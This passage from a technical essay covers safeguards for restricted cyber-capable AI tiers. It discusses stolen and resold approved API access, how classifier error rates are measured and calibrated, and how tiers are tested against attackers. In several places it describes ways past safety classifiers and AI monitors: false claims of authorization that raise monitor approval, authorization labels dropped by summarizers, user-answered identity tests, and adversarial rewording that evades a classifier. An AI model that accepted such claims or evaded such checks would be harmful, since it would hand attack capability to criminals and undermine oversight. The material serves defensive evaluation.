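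Kirk recommends that companies impose some of these controls themselves, but a provider that relies on this has to trust its customers to do it. Anthropic makes applicants attest to the security controls for their tier, whereas OpenAI verifies the required setup before a customer can use GPT-6 Cyber. An automatic expiry date or an allowlist enforced by the provider works even if the customer is careless.

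#### Limits on approved users

Leaving access off by default mainly reduces the number of places a thief can steal it from. On OpenAI's platform, a key stolen from a retailer's shopping assistant gives no Daybreak access, but a key stolen from the retailer's security team's project may give it automatically. The switch in the Codex app prevents accidental use, but a thief who controls the account can also turn it on.

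Some of Anthropic's defaults are broader. When a customer links Anthropic's service on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, approval applies to every workspace. On a Team plan, approval covers every user, so a thief who steals a marketing employee's session may get reduced blocking that the employee never needed. Anthropic could avoid this by having an administrator choose the users, as it already does for larger customers.

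Internal-use limits address resale and companies that share access too freely. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak, pass it on through a proxy or build it into a product for outsiders. A criminal reseller won't obey, but the rule gives OpenAI a clear reason to act when one small security team's account produces hundreds of unrelated conversations at all hours.

Blocking some categories of request in every tier protects against all five routes, because the block doesn't depend on who is asking. Suppose 40% of harmful requests fall into these categories and face the public threshold even in the permissive tier. That tier's miss rate then drops from 28.3% to about 20%. If half of all attackers are in that tier, the overall miss rate is about 14% instead of 18%. Honest users lose little as long as the categories cover things defenders rarely need, such as extortion, which Anthropic bans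 in every tier. The protection depends on the classifier recognizing the category, and Helton's ransomware shows that classifiers don't always do so.

#### Review and revocation

Spending alerts are the cheapest way to detect misuse, and METR added them after the theft it suffered. But they work badly for customers whose normal use is heavy or growing fast. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, cites John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that companies are still learning how much AI they need and may mistake a sudden jump for normal use. One group in Google's findings also tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

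Cost alerts are even less useful against a careful attacker who needs only a few good answers, because a single working exploit might cost very little to produce. To catch this attacker, or an insider, the provider needs to compare what the account asked for with the work the user described.

Anthropic therefore makes data retention a condition of its cyber programme. It keeps participants' conversations to look for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review what the automated systems flag. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store a customer's conversations. A customer who has that arrangement and wants to use GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

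When a provider finds misuse, it can withdraw access. Losing access evidently hurts resellers, since Jet Night has announced several outages, and Google thinks victims caused them by revoking stolen keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement whenever a provider bans an account. Revocation should work better for a verified tier, because an ordinary replacement account lacks the approval and the seller has to find another verified victim.

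Revoking one key may not be enough. In the Mandiant case, the attacker created a new service account with editing rights and exported its key, so the company would also have had to find that account. Another attacker hid an account by disguising it as an internal tool for reducing bills. If a provider suspects this kind of intrusion, it makes sense to suspend the cyber tier for the whole organization until the customer has checked its systems.

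Suspending an account can punish the wrong person. Kirk points out that stolen accounts make it harder to trace an attack to its source, because the activity appears under the victim's name. If a provider sees requests for ransomware from the incident responder's account, it can't tell whether she has turned criminal or somebody has stolen her session. It should block the requests at once, but contact her employer through a separate channel before deciding that she broke the rules.

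### The price in privacy and delay

Data retention reduces privacy more than the other controls do. An incident responder's conversations may contain a client's passwords, details of an unannounced break-in, and unfixed vulnerabilities. If the provider stores these conversations, its staff may read them, and anyone who breaks into the provider may get them. A law firm or hospital may have promised its clients or patients that no outsider will see such material.

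Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In the meantime, organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the cyber programme without retention. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption. These customers may well be more trustworthy than average, but the exemption weakens the control that works best against insiders.

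The case for retention is strongest for requests that use reduced safeguards. A provider could store those conversations for a limited time and leave the customer's other work under the ordinary privacy terms. OpenAI's switch for individual requests would make this separation fairly easy. Retention would still expose some sensitive material, but a company could keep its most confidential cases on the standard setting and accept more refusals.

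The security requirements also delay access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, although it has separately given two days as its target for Defense Access. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five business days more. A hospital that applies on the morning of a ransomware attack may have to handle the worst of it without the model. Organizations can avoid this by getting approved in advance, but only if they expect to need access.

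Allowlists and expiring keys can delay responders even after they have been approved. A responder may have to work from a client's office whose internet address is not on the list, or find at night that the key in her analysis script expired that afternoon. The provider could let a second authorized person at her firm approve a new address or a temporary credential for a few hours. The responder could then get back to work without waiting for the provider's support staff, and a thief who had stolen only her session could not approve the change alone.

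## Measuring error rates in each context

The miss rates in the worked example came from invented score distributions. A provider with a real classifier has to measure its error rates separately in each context, using requests it did not use to choose the thresholds.

### Labelling each request in each context

A provider can't count errors until it has decided what the system should do with each request in each context. Part of an invented policy might look like this:

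| Request | Unverified user | Approved defender | Approved red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how this malware hides from antivirus software | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Write a working exploit for a known flaw | Block | Block | Allow |
| Rewrite this ransomware so that antivirus software misses it | Block | Block | Block |

Writing an exploit is the correct result when a red team asks for it but a miss when an unverified user does. A single label of harmful or harmless can't record this difference, so annotators should label each request separately for each context. They should also record whether the requester was doing legitimate work, so that blocking a legitimate penetration test counts as a false block even when the policy forbids the test.

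The labels should follow the provider's own policy, because a classifier bought from someone else may enforce a different one. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested classifiers on a rule that forbids agreeing to help with a harmful request, even when the answer itself contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers whose training did not cover this rule had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they had learned.

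Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to label items according to the written policy, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. This agreement is high enough to compare classifiers but not to show that a miss rate is below 1%, since labelling errors could easily outnumber the misses. Human experts should therefore review every apparent error and a random sample of apparent successes. The sample is needed because if the language model labels a harmful request legitimate and the classifier allows it, the miss is counted as a correct decision. Users' approvals are a poor substitute for expert review, since tired users approve things they haven't read.

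### Keeping the test data separate

The provider needs three sets of labelled requests: one to train the classifier, one to choose the thresholds (the calibration set), and one to test the result. A threshold chosen on the test set is fitted partly to chance patterns in that set, so its error rates there will usually be lower than on new requests.

The test set for each context needs legitimate and harmful requests on the same topics. If the harmful requests are about ransomware and the legitimate ones are about recipes, a classifier can score well by recognizing only the topic. Schwarz's detectors blocked almost none of the challenging harmless prompts in XSTest, but they blocked most of the legitimate requests that were matched by topic to harmful ones.

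Related requests, such as rewordings of one request, messages from one conversation or attacks made from one template, should all go into the same set. If a request is in the calibration set and a rewording of it is in the test set, the test partly measures performance on a request the provider has already used. Schwarz kept both members of each pair together when refitting thresholds, and checked that no pair appeared in more than one of the four collections.

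Related requests also make a test look more informative than it is. Suppose 300 harmful cases consist of 30 requests, each in ten wordings. If the classifier treats all ten wordings of a request alike, the test provides only as much information as 30 independent cases.

### Fixing the limits and testing once

Before looking at any test results, the provider should write down the highest miss rate and false block rate it will accept in each context. It can derive these limits from the harm of each error, as in the blocking rule, or cap the miss rate directly. Schwarz also fixed his criteria in advance, but warned that they define what he was looking for in his study and are not limits for a deployed system.

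A classifier may be unable to meet its limits on both false positives and missed detections. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of thresholds for language models used as classifiers, reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false positives from 4% to 0.8%, but the model then caught 6.3 percentage points fewer of the cases it should have flagged. With GPT-4o, a similarly tight limit on false positives caused too many missed detections until the researchers averaged three runs, which let the model catch 73% of such cases with 0.5% false positives. The study recommends rejecting a classifier that can't meet the limit on one type of error without making too many of the other.

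The provider should also report the two error rates separately. Sandoval and Topcu's method made six combinations of classifier and dataset agree better with the written policy, but in one of them the share of safe items blocked rose by 7 percentage points. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this increase.

Once the provider has chosen the thresholds on the calibration set, it runs the test without changing anything. If the system fails, the provider can retrain it or move a threshold, but then needs new test cases. Even with new cases each time, repeated attempts increase the chance that an inadequate system will pass by luck. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test designed to show that its miss rate is below 1%. If the provider tests ten such classifiers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

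The test has to use the same settings as the released system. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that some reasoning models returned no score when they had too few tokens to think and answer, and that software could then fill in a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of the harmless requests, but 117 to score half of a set of harmful requests with attack text attached. A provider that checked the limit only on harmless requests could therefore release a monitor that fails on attacks. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure, not as evidence of safety.

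### How an average hides a context

Suppose a provider tests a classifier on 2,000 harmful requests from three contexts:

| Context | Harmful test cases | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | 1,700 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Coding agent | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Approved red team | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All contexts | 2,000 | 23 | 1.2% |

The overall miss rate is low because only one in 40 harmful requests comes from the red team context. If attackers steal enough red team accounts that half of all harmful requests come from that context, the overall miss rate rises to about 12%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

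A higher miss rate among verified users can be deliberate, since the blocking rule accepts more misses where harmful requests are rare. But the provider should have chosen the 24% rate in advance rather than discovering it after an incident. The worst error rate in any context is a useful summary. Schwarz uses the worst false-block rate across request categories, counting only categories with enough legitimate examples, because one with three examples can easily show 0% or 33% by chance.

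### How many cases a claim needs

If the true miss rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the provider needs enough cases that a classifier with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of missing none of them:

**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 cases.**

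The same calculation works for false blocks, using legitimate requests. The numbers below assume that the test finds no errors.

| Claim | Cases for one context | Cases per context for five contexts jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The last column is larger because it covers five claims, and each could be wrong. If each is correct with 95% confidence and the tests are independent, the chance that all five are correct can be as low as 77%. The Bonferroni correction allows each claim a 1% chance of error, so the total can't exceed 5%. The Šidák correction requires slightly fewer cases, 457 instead of 459 to claim an error rate below 1%, but Leong points out that it relies on independence, while Bonferroni holds whether or not the tests are independent. A provider that wants joint confidence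 in a miss rate and a false block rate below 1% in all five contexts is making ten claims and needs 528 cases of each kind per context.

Some impressive results are weak evidence by this standard. Schwarz's Llama detector caught all 70 harmful requests in the main set of pairs, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4.2%. Even if a detector blocked none of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, its true false-block rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and Schwarz notes that such a result leaves the risk in the wider population unresolved.

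#### When the test finds errors

With k misses in n cases, the exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, finds the miss rate p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

**Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.**

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The solution is the upper limit for the miss rate at 95% confidence.

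| Misses | Upper limit with 300 cases | Cases needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The provider has to choose a row before testing. If it plans for 299 cases, finds one miss and then adds 174 more cases in the hope of finding no other misses, it gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

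The smallest test is often a bad choice because many good classifiers fail it. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.25%, a quarter of the maximum allowed, has a 47% chance of passing the smallest test, which allows no misses in 299 cases. It has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to three misses in 773 cases.

Small samples also leave a wide range of possible error rates when errors are common. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts, or 84%. Leong uses the Wilson interval, which approximates the exact method, and gives a lower limit of 71%. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 29%.

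All these limits apply only to requests like those in the sample. If every harmful case is a single message in English, 299 successes are little evidence about long conversations in Russian. A test built from difficult cases can instead overstate the error rate in ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hard test conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Attackers may also change their methods after release, so no sample collected beforehand can include everything they will try.

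### Conformal thresholds for each group

Conformal calibration sets a threshold directly from a limit on errors. To limit misses in one context, the provider uses the kth lowest score among n harmful calibration requests from that context as the threshold. A new harmful request gets through if its score is no higher than the threshold.

The method assumes that the new request is exchangeable with the calibration requests, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 requests is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance of a miss is k / (n + 1). With 99 calibration requests and the lowest score as the threshold, this chance is 1 in 100. With fewer than 99, no observed score used as the threshold can guarantee a chance of 1% or less.

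Group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, repeats this in each context with that context's own data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses it for groups in social surveys. A single threshold calibrated on all contexts together guarantees only the average error rate, which can hide a high error rate in one context, as in the table of 2,000 requests.

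The guarantee of 1 in 100 is also an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. With 99 harmful requests, about 37% of possible calibration sets give a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds 1%. With 299 requests, and the threshold again set at the lowest score, only 5% do. This stronger guarantee needs as many cases as the test with no misses, because both depend on the probability that 299 harmful requests include none from the lowest-scoring 1%.

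*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tests software that uses surgical video to confirm when a surgeon has a safe view of the anatomy, with separate limits on false confirmations for groups of videos, including those on which experts disagreed. Group-wise conformal thresholds removed most of the excess errors on disputed videos, but in repeated calibrations on resampled data, 19–32% of the resulting systems exceeded at least one limit. A stricter procedure that certifies the particular system gave more assurance, but with one of the scoring models it confirmed only 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11 for the group-wise method. In security, the equivalent would be blocking more defenders.

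Conformal calibration doesn't make a classifier better at telling requests apart. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for any score, even one whose probabilities are badly wrong. A useless classifier can meet a limit on misses by blocking nearly everything, so the provider still has to measure false blocks at the chosen threshold.

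#### Overlapping groups

One request can belong to several groups, such as approved defenders and users of a coding agent. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles this overlap in a more general setting by using the most cautious of the groups' thresholds. For limits on missed harmful requests, that is the lowest threshold. Lowering a threshold never lets more harmful requests through, so every group's limit still holds. It can block more legitimate requests, though, so limits on false blocks need a separate check.

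*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) also uses the most conservative group threshold, after dividing the permitted chance of error among the groups. It warns that this still guarantees nothing for a group absent from the calibration data. The old limits don't automatically cover a new product that a provider adds after calibration.

#### When the data change

Exchangeability fails if the requests after release differ systematically from the calibration requests. A new model, a new kind of customer or a new attack can cause this. *ConformalGuard* recommends recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

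In principle, a provider can correct for a known change by giving more weight to calibration requests that resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this on four safety classifiers, and it failed without warning on three. The weighting method could distinguish old requests from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old request the minimum weight and the correction had no effect. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions before weighting helped with requests from a later period, increasing the share of cases the method covered correctly by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. Leong did not test whether compression also helps with other kinds of change. Collecting fresh labelled requests is slower, but seems much safer than relying on the weights.

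### Contexts with too few cases

Harmful requests from verified red teams should be rare, so a provider may have only a few dozen. The number of contexts also grows quickly, since three access tiers, three types of deployment and four categories of request make 36 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in all of them, with joint 95% confidence, takes about 655 harmful cases in each, or roughly 23,600 in total.

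The provider could pool data from several contexts. Suppose it has 60 harmful cases from each of five contexts and finds no misses. The 300 pooled cases support a miss rate below 1% for an equal mixture of the five, but each context's 60 cases support only a rate below about 5%. The provider can apply the 1% claim to each context only if it has reason to believe that harmful requests score similarly in all of them.

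If the classifier reads only the text and the tiers differ only in their thresholds, the provider may be able to score one set of harmful requests and compare the scores with every tier's threshold. If the miss rate is acceptable at the most permissive threshold, it is also acceptable at the stricter ones, because they catch everything the permissive one catches. But this works only for requests that the policy blocks in every tier, such as requests for ransomware. It also assumes that an attacker with a red team account would write the same requests as an anonymous one, whereas a careful attacker might imitate the wording of a real engagement.

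Using fewer tiers reduces the amount of data needed. If two tiers have nearly the same policy and similar users, merging them does little harm and may double the number of cases. Merging approved defenders with approved red teams would be a mistake under the example policy, because exploit requests have different labels for the two groups.

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration*, groups of 32 to 355 people gave unstable thresholds. The study uses partial pooling, which moves each group's threshold towards the overall one, by a lot for small groups and very little for large ones. This makes the thresholds more stable, but an adjusted threshold no longer has the group's original guarantee. In a security system, I would let this adjustment make a small context's threshold stricter but not more permissive.

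Often the simplest choice is to keep the stricter, tested threshold until enough evidence supports a higher one. Approved users then face false blocks, but the provider can measure these fairly quickly because it has many legitimate requests to review. It needs harmful cases to measure the extra misses from a higher threshold. Where approved users urgently need help, the provider can unblock a narrow category that the policy clearly permits and test that category first.

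### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares standard access with Daybreak Blue by the share of tasks that each model completed:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

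With Blue access, both models also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

The increases are strong evidence that approval changes what a defender can do, but completion rates don't measure classifier errors. A task may be incomplete because a classifier blocked it, the model refused or the task was too hard. If all the exploit tasks were legitimate, safeguards stopped Astra with Blue access on at most 8% of them.

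The red-teaming figure is harder to interpret. OpenAI presents the increase as support for authorized testing, but when it later described the tiers, it assigned authorized attacks to Daybreak Red. Completing a red-teaming task in Blue is a success if the policy permits the task there and a miss if it doesn't, so a reader needs the label for each task in each tier. The Astra figures may also not describe what defenders get now, since by November 2026 most Blue users had standard safeguards on that model.

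OpenAI also reports that Astra in the Blue tier fully completed 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, and offers this as evidence that the tier still restricts work outside its purpose. This figure is closer to a miss rate, but it too reflects both the safeguards and the model's ability, and an incomplete answer may still help an attacker.

The card also reports biology results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, which tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, for a miss rate of about 17% and a false block rate of about 5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding rates were about 34% and 1%. These figures combine classifier blocks with refusals by the model, so they aren't error rates for the classifier alone, and they don't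 compare ordinary users with approved biologists.

OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting for users it considers risky. At this setting, Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and it scored 0.977 out of 1 for safety on biology requests. That score doesn't measure how much legitimate work the setting refuses. OpenAI also tests its misuse monitors on a mixture of borderline requests from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. This mixture is useful for finding weaknesses but is not a sample of the requests in any one tier.

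Anthropic's published figures for its Fable models, such as interventions in fewer than 5% of sessions and the later 60% reduction in false positives, cover all of a model's users together. The Opus 5 system card is dated July 2026, and Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's three current cyber tiers opened on 6 October, so neither model's launch documents could include error rates observed in those tiers.

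Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to flag some legitimate activity by mistake, but a hospital choosing between tiers needs to know how often this happens to incident responders. To compare tiers, it would need the number of legitimate and harmful test cases in each tier, how many of each were misclassified, and the policy used to define an error. The completion rates, refusal scores and session averages described here do not provide that information for any tier.

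## Testing with false claims and monitoring after release

Even complete error rates for each tier would cover only users whose context the provider has identified correctly. Attackers lie about their context, and traffic changes after release, so the provider also has to test how the system handles false claims and keep monitoring it in use.

### Crossing requests with claims

The basic test varies three things: whether the request is harmful or legitimate, whether the user claims a context in the prompt, and whether the claim is true. If the user makes no claim, testers record whether the claim would have been true.

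Suppose a policy allows working exploits only for approved red teams, and a user requesting an exploit says "I work for an approved red team". The claim may be true or false, whether or not the user intends harm. A hobbyist testing his own server may pretend to work for a security firm, and an employee of an approved firm may want to attack a former employer.

| Claim in the prompt | Is it true? | Legitimate request | Harmful request |
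|---|---|---|---|
| None | It would be false | Block, and count a false block | Block |
| Approved red team | No | Block, count a false block, and suggest verification | Block |
| None | It would be true | Allow | Block if the content or target reveals the harm; otherwise count a miss |
| Approved red team | Yes | Allow | Block if the content or target reveals the harm; otherwise count a miss |

A user's claim should not change the decision, because the approval is attached to the account. If a false claim gets an exploit request through, anyone can get the permissive treatment by typing a sentence. If an approved tester is blocked more often after mentioning her team, the system may have the same problem Campbell and colleagues found in models from 2024. If approved and unapproved accounts get the same result, the approval probably isn't reaching the classifier.

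Testers need all eight combinations, because a system that blocks everyone who mentions authorization would pass a test made up only of harmful requests with false claims, and one that accepts every claim of authorization would pass a test made up only of honest professionals.

Some claims are true but unverified. For example, a client may have hired a tester whose firm never applied for access. The system can't distinguish her from a liar, so it should treat them the same, but blocking her still counts as a false block.

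### Changing only the unverified claim

A paired test isolates the effect of the claim. Let D(x) be 1 if the system allows request x and 0 if it blocks it, and let c be an unverified claim of permission. The rule is

**D(x + c) ≤ D(x) for every request x.**

Adding the claim may turn an allowed request into a blocked one, but never the reverse. Everything else, including the account, the model and the earlier conversation, has to stay the same.

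Testers should concentrate on requests that the system blocks without the claim, since only those can change from blocked to allowed. They should also resend each one unchanged, because a system whose answers vary will let some through on a second attempt. If 6 of 300 blocked requests get through when resent unchanged and 24 get through with the claim, the claim probably accounts for about 18 of the 24. With a classifier that always gives the same input the same score, even one request that gets through only with the claim breaks the rule.

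An overall block rate can hide this failure. If a claim unlocks 20 requests and causes the system to block 20 others, the rate stays the same, but an attacker can now get 20 answers that the system used to withhold.

Tests should use more than one wording of the false claim. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Gemma 31B that its task was authorized, then tried three other wordings on ten matched tasks. Because an attacker will use whichever wording works best, a provider should report the share of blocked requests that at least one wording unlocks.

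#### An experiment with four versions of each claim

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested eleven language models as monitors that approve or refuse an agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a data dashboard. Each monitor judged every action with no claim of authorization, with a claim marked "unverified", with an unmarked claim, and with a claim marked "verified". The table gives average approval for five of the monitors.

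| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

All eleven monitors broke the rule, because each approved more risky actions with an unmarked claim than with no claim. Seven broke it even when the claim was marked "unverified". Qwen2.5 3B went from refusing nearly everything to approving nearly everything when given a claim with an explicit warning.

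Most of these models are small, and one researcher wrote all the actions, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems that Anthropic or OpenAI use. The test design would work on any system, though, and it exposes a weakness that a test of the monitor alone would miss. Agents often summarize their work and store short notes for later steps. Hu found that five models used to compress such notes lost the "unverified" status in 36–90% of them. When the claims passed through a summarizer and a memory, without any interference from an attacker, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when the claims were still marked as unverified.

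Testers should therefore insert a false claim where it would enter the real system and let the system process it with its own summarizer and memory. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that a summary can't drop it. Adding a warning to the text works less well because it also affects legitimate work. Llama's approval of safe requests fell from 70% to 40% when they were marked "unverified".

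Testers should also continue the conversation after a model rejects a false claim. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models rejected a bare claim that the user was their developer, but the failures came after a model had invented an identity test and the user had answered it. The model had no employee records, so it could not check the answers. The researchers recorded separately whether the model set a test, whether it accepted the identity, and whether it then permitted more. A provider should also record these separately, because the model breaks the rule only when it permits more.

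### When the context is missing or out of date

Even properly verified context can become unreliable. The approval service may be down, an approval may have expired, two records may disagree, or the provider may have recently withdrawn access. In each case, the system should return to the strict threshold.

| Fault | How testers create it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Disconnect the service that stores approvals | Strict threshold until the service returns |
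| Expired | Let an approval run out during a session | Strict threshold from the next request |
| Conflicting | Approve the account but not the project, or give the agent a note that contradicts the approval record | The stricter treatment |
| Revoked | Withdraw an approval while an agent has actions waiting | Strict threshold for new requests, and a new check of the waiting actions |

These faults need separate tests because they arise in different parts of the software. A system that checks the expiry date only at login will miss an approval that expires later in the session. A system that stores approvals for an hour may handle expiry correctly, because the date is set in advance, but keep accepting an approval after the provider has revoked it.

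The test requests have to score between the two thresholds. In the worked example, the strict threshold is 2.58 and the permissive one is 3.43. The system blocks a request that scores 3 only under the strict threshold, so that request would show whether the strict threshold had returned. Requests that score 1 or 5 would not, because the system allows the first and blocks the second under either threshold.

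Testers also have to remove the approval itself. On OpenAI's platform, for example, a request that omits the optional access field can still get Daybreak Blue treatment because the project remains authorized.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) offers a small design for testing conflicting records that a provider could copy. It uses 32 invented cases in which a later summary contradicts an original record, for instance about permission to disclose something. The researchers compare labelling the summary with withholding it from the model. For an access decision, withholding the summary seems safer when the original record is available, because labels often disappeared in Hu's experiment.

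Revocation is the hardest fault to test because an agent may act long after it got permission. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has permission when it places an order, but its trading limit falls while the order waits in a queue. Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. The order carries number 41, the reduced limit creates number 42, and the software that sends orders rejects anything numbered 41. Shajari tested this in one trading prototype with a simulated broker, so the test is evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that it works in a busy cloud service. An exploit waiting to run against a client's server would need the same check.

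Returning to the strict threshold whenever the approval service fails would raise false blocks from 7.7% to 28% for the security professionals in the worked example, whose ordinary work looks dangerous. A provider might reasonably honour a recent approval for a few minutes during an outage. If it does, testers should check that the grace period ends on time and does not apply to revoked accounts.

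### Testers who choose and adapt

Testers in all the tests above work in an assigned context, but a real attacker chooses one. Suppose an attacker can reach three contexts with miss rates of 2%, 3% and 20%. Testers assigned to them at random would get about 8% of harmful requests through, but an attacker who finds the weakest context and stays there can get 20% through.

The provider therefore has to decide what an attacker could reach. This includes anything available with a free account, any deployment description that a customer can write without the provider checking it, and, since criminals steal accounts, an approved account in each tier. The provider can lend testers this access so that they don't have to steal it.

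Attackers also learn from responses. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who works out why earlier attempts failed may do better, while an early ban would limit the number of attempts. Testers should see what a real user sees, including error messages and switches to a weaker model, and face the same suspensions.

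Each tier should have its own report that covers what access the testers started with, how many attempts they made, how many harmful goals they achieved, and how long the provider took to notice. A combined success rate would depend on how many testers started in each tier, and the provider can't predict how many real attackers will start in each. The published versions can leave out the methods that worked.

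#### A second classifier as a check

Leong measured how much an attacker's knowledge can change a result. The attacker made 100 attempts to alter harmful prompts so that a classifier called DeBERTa would score them as safe, and 49 scored below its threshold. Leong then scored these 49 with other classifiers that the attack had not targeted, and raised an alarm when a classifier's score differed from DeBERTa's by more than it did for 95% of clean inputs.

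| Second classifier | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 (76%) |
| Text-Moderation | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| Either of the two | 48 of 49 (98%) |

The results were worse when the attacker could attack both classifiers at once. In a separate experiment on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, this attacker got both scores below the threshold for 6 of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged. The attacker had access to the internals of both models, which outsiders usually lack, and 13 prompts is a small sample. Still, a provider that tested only the simpler attack could easily overestimate its protection.

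The check also failed to flag harmful prompts when the classifiers agreed. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 as the pair, it flagged only 1 of 50. Most of the unflagged prompts would not have been misses, because both models already gave the prompts high harm scores on average. However, the check would also fail to flag a harmful prompt if both models wrongly scored it as safe.

A second classifier can catch some disguised wording, but it adds no evidence about who is asking if it also uses only the text.

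### Detecting changes in traffic

After release, a provider doesn't know the correct label for a request until somebody reviews it. The provider can track the block rate without review, but Sandoval and Topcu point out that it may not show the most important change. If attackers find wording that the classifier passes, their requests count as allowed traffic and don't add to the number of blocks.

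Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, tries to detect such errors without labels. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small models that take its internal activations as input. One estimates the probability that a decision to allow contradicts the provider's written policy, and the other does the same for a decision to block. If the estimated probability is above 50%, the system reverses the decision.

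The small models learned from policy labels supplied by GPT-5-Nano. Across the six combinations of classifier and dataset, agreement with the policy rose by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, and the corrections caught 29–81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed.

Agreement with human labels did not always improve. For the classifier WildGuard, it fell from 98.7% to 95.7% on one dataset. WildGuard had trained on part of that dataset, which may explain its high starting figure, but the drop still illustrates that the method moves a classifier towards the judgements of whoever supplies the labels.

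#### Ten simulated campaigns

The system also uses the same estimates to detect drift. It counts decisions that look doubtful and raises an alarm when their number stays above the usual level. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu took ordinary traffic screened by Llama Guard 3 and mixed in one of ten categories of material that the small models had not seen in training. They steadily raised the share of this material from zero to 30% over 19,000 items and ran each category ten times.

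| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 100 of 100 |
| Injected share of traffic at the first alarm | 11.5% (median) |
| False alarms on clean traffic | 14 of 90 runs |
| Repaired without retraining the classifier | 79 of 100 runs |
| Labels used for each run | 600 (median) |

At that rate of increase, about 420 injected items would have arrived before the median alarm. The signal can therefore reveal a large campaign but not a careful attacker who needs only a few answers. In a verified tier where 1 request in 30,000 is harmful, that share would have to grow more than 3,000-fold to reach 11.5% of traffic.

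A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, with a median injected share of 13.4%, but had no false alarms in the same 90 clean runs. The new method's main advantage is that it can also correct the decisions.

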